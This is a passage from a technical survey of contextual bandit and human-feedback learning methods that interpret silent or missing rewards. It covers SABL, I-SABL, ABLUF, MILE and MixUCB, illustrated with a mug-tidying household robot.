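The solution is u = 1 and v = 1/9. The 400 "good" reports therefore represent 800 correct placements and the 180 "wrong" reports represent 200 errors, which gives the true accuracy of 0.8. Averaging the reports alone would give 0.69.

The two equations must be different enough to have a single solution, a condition that Mahrooghi and colleagues call completeness. If the owner found the mug equally fast after correct and wrong placements, the second equation would be a multiple of the first, and many pairs of u and v would fit. If the speeds differed only slightly, small errors in the counts would produce large errors in the solution. Their regret guarantee therefore requires a limit on how close the equations come to being multiples of each other. The guarantee also weakens as the reporting rate for any outcome approaches zero.

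With only a "good" button, the reporting rate for errors is zero. The "wrong" column is empty, the silent rounds number 400 and 200, and the equations become 360u = 400 and 40u = 200. No value of u satisfies both, because the method works by scaling up the errors that the owner reports, and here there are none.

### Filling in the missing rewards

A learner can also guess the missing reward instead of skipping the round. Bouneffouf and colleagues' algorithm does this within LinUCB, a UCB algorithm for contextual bandits. LinUCB assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of the context's features. For each action, it keeps a matrix A, which summarizes the contexts where it has tried that action, and a vector b, which is the sum of those contexts multiplied by their rewards. The estimated weights are A⁻¹b, and the exploration bonus is larger for contexts unlike those summarized in A.

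The algorithm groups all the contexts it has seen into clusters, including those without rewards. When a reward is missing, it finds the cluster nearest to the current context and uses that cluster's average reward instead. It can also combine several nearby clusters, but the experiments used only one. The researchers tested the method on four data sets, counting a choice as accurate if it matched the best action. The table gives the results when 75% of the rewards were missing. The range for the new algorithm covers five settings, from 2 to 20 clusters.

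| Data set | Actions | Ordinary LinUCB | With filled-in rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Advertisements | 2 | 78.6% | 88.1–89.6% |
| CNAE-9 | 9 | 48.3% | 46.1–52.1% |
| Warfarin (drug doses) | 3 | 61.0% | 59.4–62.4% |
| Covertype | 7 | 88.0% | 78.4–83.7% |

Filling in rewards helped a lot on one data set and hurt on another. Bouneffouf and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the contexts form natural clusters. They point out that two dimensions capture nearly all the variation in the advertising and Warfarin contexts but only 29.7% in Covertype. However, the figure for CNAE-9 is even lower, at 13.9%, and filling in rewards still helped there for most of the cluster counts tested.

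The method adds each silent round to A, so the bonus shrinks as if a real report had arrived, even though the learner has only repeated an earlier average. It also copies any bias in the reports. For the owner who comments on surprises, half of the reports for each place are "good", so the robot would fill in every blank with 0.5 and still couldn't tell the cupboard from the desk. The paper's regret bound improves as more rewards go missing, but the proof assumes that the errors in the filled-in rewards average out to zero.

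Lin (2020), in *Online Semi-Supervised Learning in Contextual Bandits with Episodic Reward*, argues that a user's inactivity is a mixture of positive and negative feedback. Lin compared a version of LinUCB that counts missing feedback as a reward of 0 with a new algorithm, BerlinUCB. When feedback is missing, the basic version of BerlinUCB updates the matrix A but not the vector b. A reward of 0 in LinUCB also updates A and adds nothing to b, so the two algorithms, as printed, treat missing feedback the same way, and the comparison can't show whether ignoring it is better. To ignore a round completely, LinUCB has to leave both A and b unchanged.

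Lin's versions with clustering differ because they guess the missing reward from earlier labelled contexts. In a handwritten digit recognition task where the learner saw only 10% of the rewards, one of these versions reached 31% accuracy and ordinary LinUCB reached 8%. Random guessing among the ten digits would give 10%. Another clustering method reached just under 10%, so the benefit depended heavily on how the algorithm formed its guesses.

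### Silent rounds in the room-tidying task

McNeill and Lyons tested several ways of handling missing feedback with their simulated room-tidying robot, which chose among many destinations for each item. They compared LinUCB with epsilon-greedy, a simpler method that usually picks the action with the highest estimate but picks one at random with a small probability, ε. Epsilon-greedy's early performance and overall accuracy improved when the robot learned from rounds with no response and carefully managed which past rounds it remembered. But a baseline LinUCB learner was simpler than this modified version and did better on both measures.

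The related thesis by McNeill (2019), *A Contextual Bandit Approach to General Robot Intelligence with Commonsense Reasoning*, varied the share of rounds with feedback from 100% down to 25%. The improved epsilon-greedy robot learned from rounds without feedback, deleted them from memory once they were no longer useful, and drew on ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Together, these changes raised its early accuracy from about 10% to 40% and cut the number of rounds before most decisions were correct by 15% to 28%. Because these figures are for all three changes combined, the contribution of learning from rounds without feedback could be much smaller. LinUCB reached a total accuracy of about 90% with feedback in only 25% of rounds.

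Silent rounds could be useful early in training even if the operator's silence has nothing to do with correctness. A robot that is right 10% of the time makes an error in 90% of its silent rounds, so guessing that a silent round was an error is usually correct. Once the robot is right 90% of the time, the same guess is wrong in 90% of silent rounds. That would be a good reason to use these rounds at first and delete them later.

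## Decoding silence with a model of the teacher

Loftin and colleagues treat feedback as a message, so the meaning of silence depends on the teacher's habits. Silence means "wrong" when it comes from a dog trainer who only gives treats, but "right" when it comes from one who only scolds. They therefore reject the assumption, made by a learner that ignores silence, that silence is equally likely after correct and wrong actions.

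Peng, Loftin and colleagues, in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, note that a dog trainer's silence could plausibly mean "try something else" or "carry on and a treat will come". Recording silence as a number doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing*, point out that if praise is +1 and punishment is −1, a 0 could be a reason to keep the action, since it is better than −1, or to change it, since the learner might have earned +1.

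### The feedback model

Loftin and colleagues describe a teacher with three numbers. The teacher first judges whether the action was the correct one for the context, and misjudges it with probability e. After an action that looks correct, the teacher stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise praises it. After an action that looks wrong, the teacher stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise punishes it. Silence can therefore follow a correct action in two ways, with or without a misjudgement, and the same goes for a wrong action:

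P(silence | correct) = (1 − e)μ₊ + eμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = eμ₊ + (1 − e)μ₋.

The difference between the two is (1 − 2e)(μ₊ − μ₋). If the teacher judges better than a coin flip (e < 1/2), silence is evidence for an action when μ₊ is larger than μ₋ and against it when μ₋ is larger, though misjudgements shrink the difference.

Suppose the household robot can also put mugs on a shelf, which gives it four places to choose from, and exactly one of them is correct. Each place starts with a probability of 0.25. The robot tries the desk and its owner stays silent. Take an owner who misjudges 5% of placements and has a reward-focused strategy, with μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9. Silence then has probability 0.14 if the desk is correct and 0.86 if it is wrong, so by Bayes' rule the desk's new probability is

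0.25 × 0.14 / (0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.86) ≈ 0.05.

Other owners' silences lead to different conclusions from the same starting point.

| Owner | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence if correct | Silence if wrong | Desk's probability after one silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
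| Praise-only, skips half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.15 |

The balanced owner's silence doesn't change the odds that a placement was correct, so ignoring silence is the special case where μ₊ equals μ₋. The praise-only owner has a single "good" button, so their silences are ambiguous zeros. If that owner never misjudged a placement, each silence would multiply the odds by 0.5, which is 1 minus the crediting rate. With 5% misjudgements, each silence multiplies them by 0.54.

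The strength of the evidence from explicit feedback doesn't depend on the owner's habits in this way. Praise has probability (1 − e)(1 − μ₊) after a correct action and e(1 − μ₊) after a wrong one. The factor 1 − μ₊ cancels, so praise multiplies the odds that the action was correct by (1 − e)/e, which is 19 here. Similarly, punishment divides those odds by 19.

### SABL: learning when the habits are known

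Loftin and colleagues turned this model into an algorithm called strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL). The designer supplies e, μ₊ and μ₋, and the learner works as follows.

1. Give every action in every context the same probability of being the correct one.
2. When a context comes up, take the action with the highest probability.
3. Wait for feedback until the round ends. If the teacher responds more than once, keep only the last response, so that the teacher can undo a slip.
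4. For each candidate action, multiply its probability by the chance of that feedback if the candidate were correct.
5. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and go on to the next round.

After the reward-focused owner's silence about the desk, the other three places have a probability of 0.32 each. The robot tries the cupboard next and gets another silence, which leaves the desk and the cupboard at 0.07 each and the dishwasher and the shelf at 0.43 each. It then tries the dishwasher, and the owner's praise raises the dishwasher's probability to 0.93. If the robot had ignored the two silences, the same praise would have raised that probability to only 0.86.

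SABL has no separate rule for exploring, but with a praise-only owner it doesn't get stuck the way TAMER does. Suppose the owner skips half the deserved praise and presses "good" by mistake for a mug on the desk. The press multiplies the desk's odds by 19 and each later silence multiplies them by 0.54, so after five silences the desk is less likely to be correct than the places the robot hasn't tried.

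A learner that averages rewards could also account for the teacher's habits by counting a punishment-focused teacher's silence as a positive reward smaller than the one for praise. Loftin and colleagues explain that this can go wrong once the learner has found the correct action. The teacher then mostly stays silent, and each silence lowers the action's average from the high value set by early praise, so the learner may eventually switch to another action. SABL adds up evidence instead of averaging rewards, so each of those silences makes it more confident that the action is correct.

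SABL's weakness is that the designer has to specify the owner's strategy correctly. Suppose the designer assumes a punishment-focused owner, but the owner is reward-focused. The robot puts a mug in the wrong place and the owner says nothing, as happens 86% of the time. The probability the robot assigns to that place rises from 0.25 to 0.67, so it puts the next mug there too. Another silence raises the probability to 0.93. Only a punishment could correct the error, but punishments are rare and the silences usually outweigh them.

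### I-SABL: learning the habits as well

Since a designer rarely knows a teacher's habits in advance, Loftin and colleagues developed a second version, I-SABL, that infers them. I-SABL can start from contexts where explicit feedback has already made the correct action clear. For example, suppose praise has established where mugs and books go. The robot looks back and finds that its owner was silent after 2 of 20 correct placements and 18 of 20 wrong ones. It can infer that the owner is reward-focused, so when it puts the keys somewhere new and hears nothing, it can treat the silence as a strong sign of an error.

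In practice the robot is unsure about both the correct actions and the teacher's habits. I-SABL looks for the policy that best explains the whole history of feedback, averaged over all possible habits, with every combination of μ₊ and μ₋ equally likely at the start. Checking each policy separately soon becomes impractical, because 20 contexts and four actions already give 4²⁰ policies, or about a trillion.

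I-SABL therefore uses expectation maximization, a standard iterative method. It starts with a random guess at the policy. In the expectation step, it weights each combination of μ₊ and μ₋ by how well that combination would explain the history if the guessed policy were correct. In the maximization step, it uses those weights to choose a new policy. It repeats both steps until the policy stops changing, and runs the whole procedure again after every round of training.

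The maximization step is simple because it handles each context separately. Loftin and colleagues show that the best action in a context is the one with the highest value of

α(praises − punishments) + β(silences),

where the counts cover only the rounds in which the learner took that action in that context. Dividing α and β by the same constant makes them easier to interpret. Then α is ln((1 − e)/e), the strength of one explicit response, and β is the weighted average, over all combinations of habits, of

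ln[P(silence | correct) / P(silence | wrong)].

With e = 0.05, α is 2.94. If the robot is sure that its owner is reward-focused, with the values used above, β is −1.82, so a silence counts as about 62% of a punishment. For the punishment-focused owner, β is +1.82, and a silence counts as about 62% of a praise. For the praise-only owner who skips half, β is −0.62, and a silence counts as about a fifth of a punishment. Before the robot has any evidence about its owner's habits, the positive and negative values cancel and β is zero. I-SABL then ignores silence and uses only the difference between positive and negative critiques, as Griffith and colleagues do in policy shaping. It gives silence weight as evidence about the teacher accumulates.

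That evidence has to include some explicit feedback. If the owner has never responded, the robot may have been right every time with an owner who only scolds, or wrong every time with an owner who only praises, and both explanations fit the history equally well.

### Tests with simulated teachers

Loftin and colleagues tested the inference on simulated teachers in contextual bandits with 2 to 20 contexts and 2 to 4 actions. Each teacher had a randomly chosen target policy and gave feedback exactly as the model describes, with e = 0.2, the value the learners assumed. The researchers varied μ₊ and μ₋ from 0 to 0.8, keeping their sum at 1 or below. The learners acted at random while tracking the most likely policy, so the test measured only how fast they could interpret feedback.

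They compared I-SABL with a version of SABL that assumed a balanced teacher and so ignored silence. I-SABL's advantage grew as μ₊ and μ₋ moved apart, and I-SABL still performed well when the teacher really was balanced.

A second test used a grid of 15 by 15 squares, where the learner had to work out which of 48 squares was the goal and which of two kinds of obstacle to avoid. Unlike in a bandit problem, each move determines where the learner is next, but the learner has to interpret silence in the same way. The 48 goals and four obstacle rules gave 192 possible policies. The table shows the average number of steps before the learner identified the right one.

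| Simulated teacher | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44.4 | 46.7 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| Reward-focused | 68.7 | 152.8 | 65.0 | mostly failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76.2 | 190.9 | mostly failed | 51.3 |

With a reward-focused or punishment-focused teacher, a learner that ignored silence took more than twice as long to train as I-SABL. A learner that assumed the opposite strategy did far worse, failing to find the correct policy in most runs. I-SABL, which infers the teacher's strategy, trained almost as fast as SABL given the correct strategy. For the reward-focused teacher, I-SABL took 68.7 steps and SABL took 65.0, each with a 95% confidence interval of more than 20 steps either way, so the difference could easily be chance.

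Decoding silence also reduced the teacher's work. The punishment-focused teacher gave I-SABL 14.8 explicit responses on average, compared with 37.4 for the learner that ignored silence. As the learner improved, this teacher had less to punish and was silent more often, which I-SABL could treat as approval.

These tests favor decoding because the simulated teachers followed the model that the learners used. On the grid, I-SABL also chose among only three strategies, one of which matched the teacher's exactly. A real teacher's habits might not fit any of the three.

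One way to avoid inferring what silence means is to agree on its meaning beforehand. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a study in which researchers changed what trainers meant by silence by telling them that the learner would interpret it as positive or as negative. If trainers follow such instructions, SABL could start with suitable values of μ₊ and μ₋.

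### What the model takes for granted

The rewards from a "good" button reveal only the product of the correctness rate and the crediting rate. I-SABL still appears to recover the owner's habits from them because it assumes that each context has exactly one correct action, which is always correct there. The correctness rate is then 1 or 0, so the crediting rate is the only unknown.

If that assumption is false, the ambiguity returns but is harder to notice. Suppose again that the cupboard is correct for 80% of mugs and the owner praises half of the correct placements. The robot gets 40 presses in 100 rounds. I-SABL cannot represent an action that is correct 80% of the time. If it settles on the cupboard, it will treat the cupboard as always correct and estimate that the owner leaves nearly 60% of correct placements unpraised, because it counts the robot's mistakes as correct placements that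 went unpraised.

SABL can also settle on the wrong place. Suppose its model of this owner's habits is correct, and the robot earns an early press at the desk, which is correct for 60% of mugs. Each press adds 2.94 to the desk's score and each silence subtracts 0.62. After 100 desk placements with 30 presses, the score is about 45, while the untried cupboard is still at 0. SABL then treats the desk as almost certainly the one correct place, and the robot has no reason to try anywhere else. A learner that counted zeros as low rewards and kept exploring would eventually find the cupboard.

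For tasks with a goal, Peng and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to count an action as correct if it belongs to any of the best ways of reaching the goal. Several actions can then be correct at once. This helps when the owner would be equally happy with two places, but it doesn't allow for places that are right only some of the time.

The model also assumes that the teacher's habits stay the same throughout a session. Suppose a reward-focused owner praises the robot five times for using the cupboard and then, satisfied, stops responding. The robot still counts each silence as 62% of a punishment. After the ninth silence, the cupboard's score falls below that of an untried place, and the robot abandons a correct habit. Some designers ignore silence to avoid this failure. I-SABL could adjust its estimate of the owner's habits, but only slowly, because it gives old and new rounds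 equal weight. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that some participants changed strategy during training, and suggest extending the model to cover this.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) treats feedback as dependent on the learner's current behavior. For example, an owner might praise the robot for putting a mug on the desk while it still leaves most mugs on the floor, but say nothing about the desk once it usually puts mugs in the cupboard. The owner responds differently to the same action in the same context because they are judging improvement.

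According to Peng and colleagues, the model also uses the same μ₊ and μ₋ in every context. An owner who praises tidy books but takes tidy mugs for granted would violate this assumption, and what the robot learned from the books would mislead it about the mugs. A button press that comes a moment late also misleads the robot, which credits the praise to the next placement and counts the silence against the correct one.

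### Praise that fades with distance

In SABL's model, every wrong action is equally wrong. He, Chen and An (2020) object in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* that people often praise an action that is only close to the best one, especially when they aren't sure which action is best. Someone who likes a lamp at half brightness will probably also approve of a setting just above it.

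In their model, the actions lie on a scale and the chance of praise falls with the distance d from the teacher's preferred action:

P(praise) = G exp(−d²/2σ²)

P(punishment) = W[1 − 0.99 exp(−d²/2σ²)].

The teacher stays silent with the remaining probability. G is the chance of praise for the preferred action, W is the maximum chance of punishment, and σ determines how quickly the teacher's approval fades. The factor 0.99 leaves a small chance of punishment even for the preferred action. Suppose a user mostly praises, with G = 0.9 and W = 0.1, and σ is one step on the dial.

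| Steps from the preferred level | Praise | Silence | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

For this user, silence at one level is also evidence against its neighbors. If the user says nothing at level 5, level 5 is probably not the favorite, and levels 4 and 6 become less likely than levels farther away. SABL would lower the probability of only level 5 and treat the other levels alike.

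The extra parameter σ makes the calculation harder, because it has no upper limit and the learner can't simply average over all its values. ABLUF, the algorithm from He and colleagues, alternates between estimating the preferred actions and estimating σ. It holds σ fixed while it finds the most likely preferred actions by expectation maximization, much as I-SABL does. Then it holds those actions fixed and adjusts σ in small steps, by gradient descent, until the predicted drop in praise matches the drop in the feedback so far.

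Xu He and colleagues tested ABLUF with 40 students who trained a lamp with ten brightness levels for reading, watching videos and talking. They compared it with I-SABL and with a UCB algorithm that counted silence as 0. They also let the students set the brightness themselves.

| Method | Average steps per situation |
|---|---|
| ABLUF | 5.96 |
| Students choose the level directly | 7.85 |
| I-SABL | 8.21 |
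| UCB, silence counted as 0 | 14.72 |

Both algorithms that modelled the teacher needed far fewer steps than UCB. But UCB also explores and uses explicit feedback differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from interpreting silence. ABLUF's advantage over I-SABL could come entirely from letting praise for one level count toward its neighbors. The students also had to press a button marked "No Feedback" to give none, so their silences were deliberate, unlike those of an owner distracted by a phone call.

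ABLUF had some tolerance for unusual teachers. In a simulation with four contexts and six actions, He and colleagues drew the chances of each response at random, requiring only that the best action have the highest chance of praise and the lowest chance of punishment. ABLUF still did better than I-SABL and UCB. Its estimate of σ was less reliable. With four contexts and nine actions, 15 rounds per context were too few for the algorithm to settle on the best actions, and the estimate moved in the wrong direction. ABLUF also needs actions with a natural order, such as the brightness levels of a lamp, so it doesn't suit a choice among a cupboard, a desk and a dishwasher.

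I-SABL and ABLUF both learn how often a teacher responds, but I-SABL needs the designer to supply the error rate e. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) estimate the reliability of each of several trainers as feedback comes in, and give less weight to responses from unreliable ones. Their method extends policy shaping and uses only the numbers of positive and negative responses, so it doesn't decode silence.

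### When people can take over the controls

Recent robotics research has applied the same idea to supervisors who can take over a robot's controls. In this setting, silence means letting the robot carry on. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue in *MILE* that this silence is informative, because a supervisor who chooses not to step in presumably finds the robot's behavior good enough.

Instead of giving the supervisor fixed rates of silence, they derive the chance of a takeover from what the supervisor stands to gain:

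P(takeover) = Φ(value of the supervisor's action − expected value of the robot's action − c).

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution, and c is the effort of stepping in. If the supervisor's action is better than the robot's by 2 units, the chance of a takeover is 84% when c is 1 and 16% when c is 3. Holding back is therefore strong evidence that the robot is doing well when stepping in is easy, but weaker evidence when it takes a lot of effort, because the supervisor may let a poor action pass.

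The robot's value in this formula is the value the supervisor expects, since the supervisor decides before seeing the action. MILE therefore trains two neural networks together, one for the robot's policy and one for the supervisor's mental picture of the robot. Both learn from the silent moments as well as the takeovers. In a test where a real robot arm had to fit a block through a matching hole, MILE reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of training with three attempts each. Other methods that learned from the same kind of takeovers struggled to improve.

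Korkmaz and Bıyık also tested the model of the supervisor in a study with 10 people. The model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained to classify them, and better than always predicting no takeover. But they note that its predictions depend only on the current situation, while a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers from a mistake.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found that people do something like this. They recorded 8 people supervising a simulated robot for about 200,000 steps across three tasks. People tended to take over when the robot's progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed. The robot's actions at those moments were almost as good, relative to the best available action, as when people didn't take over.

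If people respond to a lack of progress, silence after a single bad action is weak evidence that the action was acceptable, because the supervisor may not have lost patience yet. The same could happen in a contextual bandit, even though one action doesn't affect the next context. For example, an owner might press "wrong" only after finding several mugs on the desk in one week, and SABL would count the earlier silences as independent judgements of each mug.

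Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that is more likely to step in when recent progress falls below a threshold. When they used it to rank six learning algorithms, the ranking exactly matched the one from real people. The ranking from a simulated supervisor that reacted to individual bad actions matched less well. The result supports their account of when people step in, though they tested only six algorithms and had tuned the supervisor on human data. Their own learning algorithm gives the robot a bonus for the actions people took when they stepped in and relies on the task's own reward for everything else, without trying to decode silence.

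## Getting a clearer signal instead of interpreting the zero

Averaging, ignoring and decoding zeros each depend on an assumption that may be impossible to test from the rewards alone. But the household robot's owner knows where mugs belong, so the robot could find out what any zero meant by asking the owner, "Was that right?"

### What a question is worth

Suppose the robot asks about its zeros and the owner always answers correctly. A zero follows a correct action with probability p(1 − q)/(1 − pq), so the average number of questions for each unrewarded correct action the robot finds is

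(1 − pq) / [p(1 − q)].

If the owner rewards half of the robot's correct actions (q = 0.5), there are on average 1.5 zeros for every correct action that went unrewarded when the robot is right 80% of the time, and 5.7 when it is right 30% of the time. If the owner rewards nine correct actions in ten, these figures rise to 3.5 and 24, because few correct actions go unrewarded.

A "no" is also useful because it confirms an error. A robot that asks about every zero has clean rewards again, so it needs fewer rounds to compare two places. The table shows how many rounds it needs when q = 0.5 before its estimate of the gap between the places has a typical error as small as the gap itself.

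| Accuracy of the two places | Rounds without asking | Rounds with asking | Questions | Rounds saved per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.02 | 590 | 290 | 286 | 1 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 90 | 20 | 13 | 5 |
| 0.98 and 0.96 | 9,990 | 290 | 149 | 65 |

Asking therefore pays best when the learner is already mostly right, which is also when zeros are hardest to interpret.

The robot can estimate its own accuracy, p, by asking about only a sample of the zeros. Suppose 40% of cupboard rounds in a long log earned a press, and the robot asks about 100 random zeros. If 67 of them followed correct placements, then p is about 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.8, and the chance that a correct placement earns a press, q, is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The typical error in p is about 3 percentage points. Other ways to get this information include testing the owner's habits on items with known answers and rechecking answers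 that an automatic checker rejected.

To decide how often to ask, a learner needs to know what each question costs. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies a bandit that sees a reward only if it pays a fixed cost c, which is added to its regret. Roughly, n questions add cn to the regret and leave the learner's estimates off by about 1/√n, which can add that much regret in each of T rounds. The total, cn + T/√n, is smallest when n is proportional to T^(2/3), and regret then grows at the same rate. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) covers a family of problems with this rate, including bandits with paid observations. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) studies a contextual version in which the learner can also pay to find out about actions it didn't take.

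Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while the usual √T is 1,000. These learners get no information from rounds they don't pay for, but the robot still gets presses in those rounds. If q is constant, the presses alone are enough for √T. T^(2/3) is a better guide when q varies so much that the presses could mislead the robot.

### Learners that choose when to ask

"Was that right?" is a poor question for a robot that is still a beginner. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the owner would answer "no" 82% of the time after a zero reward, and the robot still wouldn't know which of the other places was correct. It would do better to ask where the mug belongs before moving it.

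The feeding robot in *To Ask or Not To Ask* asks this kind of question. It can tell whether it has picked up a piece of food, so its zeros are not ambiguous, but it faces the same choice between acting alone and interrupting someone. Its algorithm, LinUCB-QG, calculates a worst-case gap:

G = optimistic estimate for the second-best action − pessimistic estimate for the best action.

The robot asks a question when G is larger than the question's predicted workload multiplied by an adjustable weight. For example, if the two best actions have estimated success rates of 0.7 and 0.6, each uncertain by 0.2, then G is the upper estimate for the second action minus the lower estimate for the first, or 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Once the uncertainty has shrunk to 0.05, G is zero and the robot acts without asking.

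To predict workload, the researchers ran an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 other people. Participants received questions from a "robot" every minute or two and rated how demanding each one was. In some conditions, they were also adding numbers or transcribing a video. A linear model then predicted workload from its starting level and the recent history of questions.

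The average workload score was 0.40 for the people with limitations and the therapists, and 0.36 for everyone else. This small difference had a large effect in simulation. With a workload model trained on people without limitations, LinUCB-QG asked for help with 80% of the foods. With a model trained on the people with limitations and the therapists, it asked for help with only 8%, and its success rate was no better than that of LinUCB, which never asks.

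The researchers then tested a real robot arm with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis. LinUCB-QG's task success was 26% higher than LinUCB's, and the change in workload was 47% lower than with a robot that always asked. In most trials, LinUCB-QG asked for help with the banana, which LinUCB struggled to pick up, and handled the carrot and cantaloupe alone.

*MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule. The learner picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate, then subtracts that action's pessimistic estimate from its optimistic one. If the difference is at least a threshold Δ, the learner asks a human expert to choose instead. Assuming that rewards are a linear function of the features, Su and colleagues prove that the learner never acts alone when its action is more than Δ worse than the best one. The upper limit on the number of questions to the expert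 grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but it also grows with 1/Δ², so halving the threshold can quadruple the questions.

In MixUCB, the expert can name an action, name an action and let the learner see its reward, or predict the reward of every action. MixUCB learns from the expert's choice as well as from rewards. This could help with ambiguous zeros, because an owner who chooses the cupboard gives evidence that it is correct even if no press follows. However, the proof assumes that the true reward function fits both the expert's choices and the observed rewards, and withheld rewards could violate that assumption.

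Experts also make mistakes. In MixUCB's model, an expert picks each action with probability proportional to e^(α × reward), where a higher α means a more reliable expert. If one action is worth 1 and two others are worth 0, an expert with α = 1 picks the best one only 58% of the time, while one with α = 5 picks it 99% of the time. In a synthetic test with α = 1, the two versions that relied on the expert's choices earned less in total than LinUCB, although they eventually chose well on their own. The version that received accurate rewards for every action earned more. All three soon stopped asking the expert for help, after about 100 rounds if the expert only named an action and after fewer than 30 otherwise.

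The versions that learned from experts' choices did better on real data about food, heart disease and medical images. Linear models predicted the rewards poorly on these data but could still learn which action to choose.

### How questions affect the person answering

The main objection to asking is that it burdens people and may change how they answer. In the feeding study, people reported more effort and time pressure with a robot that always asked. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026) describes a system in which an expert helps a language model choose how to transform a data set. To avoid overloading the expert with constant questions, the system asks only when the possible improvement might outweigh the extra work.

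The burden also varies from person to person. The feeding study's participant with multiple sclerosis reported low workload with every method. The researchers suggest this was because answering was simple and the participant was used to asking for help in daily life. One case can't show how common this is, but it is a reason to estimate workload for each user.

Frequent questions could plausibly change people's answers, but none of these experiments tested this. Suppose the owner gets tired of the questions and says "yes" to a third of the wrong placements. The cupboard's apparent accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.87 and the desk's from 0.6 to 0.73. The cupboard still ranks first, but the gap is a third smaller and the robot looks more reliable than it is.

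The owner may also stop pressing the button, knowing that the robot will ask anyway. If q falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the robot gets 84 zeros per 100 cupboard rounds instead of 60, so it has to ask 40% more questions. Asking about only a small random sample of the zeros would limit the interruptions and the owner's incentive to stop pressing, since the owner could not count on a question every time they didn't press.

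### Corrections that people make anyway

Users sometimes correct a learner without being asked. When a phone suggests the wrong word, the user ignores it and types the right one. *Leveraging User-Triggered Supervision in Contextual Bandits* (Agarwal, Gentile and Marinov, 2023) studies learners with this kind of feedback. In each round, the learner gets either a reward for its suggestion or a 0 along with the user's own answer. Similarly, the robot's owner might move a misplaced mug, and the robot could check later where the mug ended up.

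In this setting, Agarwal and colleagues assume that if the user doesn't correct the learner by supplying an answer, the learner's action was within a distance ν of the one the user wanted, on a scale from 0 to 1. For words, the distance could measure difference in meaning. Under this assumption, the learner can treat its own uncorrected action as the user's answer, with an error of at most ν.

Without that assumption, the corrections are a biased sample, because users supply them only when they reject a suggestion. The learner can get unbiased answers by sometimes using a "revealing action", such as offering no suggestion so that the user has to type the word. But each time it does this, it gives up the chance to make a useful suggestion.

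The learner has two goals: to earn high rewards and to stay close to what users would have chosen. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the learner can't always do very well at both. If its loss on closeness grows as T^α, there are problems where its regret in rewards grows as T^(1−α/2). The two rates are equal at T^(2/3). Agarwal and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves this rate for both goals by starting with a period of revealing actions and random actions.

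Both rates improve to √T when uncorrected actions are close enough to what the user wanted. Ignoring constants, ν must be at most 1/√T if the learner treats uncorrected actions as the user's answers. It can be as large as 1/T^(1/4) if the learner also uses the revealing action at random, with probability ν/T^(1/4), and gives those rounds extra weight. This is the same kind of doubly robust correction that Palomba uses for missing rewards. Over 10,000 rounds, the two limits on ν are 0.01 and 0.1, and at the second limit the learner uses the revealing action about 100 times.

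These methods need to know ν in advance, and Agarwal and colleagues leave it to future studies to check whether real users behave this way. An owner who is too busy to move a mug off the desk would not behave this way, and the robot would wrongly conclude that the desk was a good place for the mug.

### Knowing whether anyone is watching

A camera that detects whether the owner is watching could prevent this mistake. Suppose the robot is right 80% of the time, and the owner watches half the rounds and praises 90% of the correct placements they see.

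| In 100 rounds | Praise | Silence after correct | Silence after wrong | Chance that a silence followed a correct placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | 36 | 4 | 10 | 0.29 |
| Not watching | 0 | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| All rounds | 36 | 44 | 20 | 0.69 |

When the camera shows that the owner is watching, silence is strong evidence of an error; otherwise it isn't evidence either way, and the estimate stays at 0.8. Without the camera, the robot can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to apply the average of 0.69 to all 64 silences.

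In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018) use a person's attention to decide when a robot should experiment. The robot learns to push a cup to a target on a table. When someone is watching, half of the time it tries an action the person hasn't seen, if there is one, and otherwise it prefers actions with more positive than negative feedback. When nobody is watching, it keeps to those actions where it can. The robot therefore does its riskier learning when feedback is likely, rather than trying to interpret silence.

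In simulation, the teacher responded 90% of the time when attentive and never otherwise. When the teacher was attentive for only two blocks of ten episodes out of 100, the total reward over the learning period was 44% higher than with ordinary policy shaping. When the teacher was always attentive, it was 6% higher. A study with people produced usable data from ten participants, and the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also fixed the periods of attention in advance, so the robot never had to detect them. A real camera could mistake a person who is facing the robot but thinking about something else for an attentive teacher.

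Experimenting only under supervision can also distort a simple average of rewards. If the robot tries the dishwasher when the owner is watching and uses the cupboard when the owner is away, only the dishwasher can earn praise. A robot that counts zeros as low rewards must therefore include whether the owner is watching in the context.
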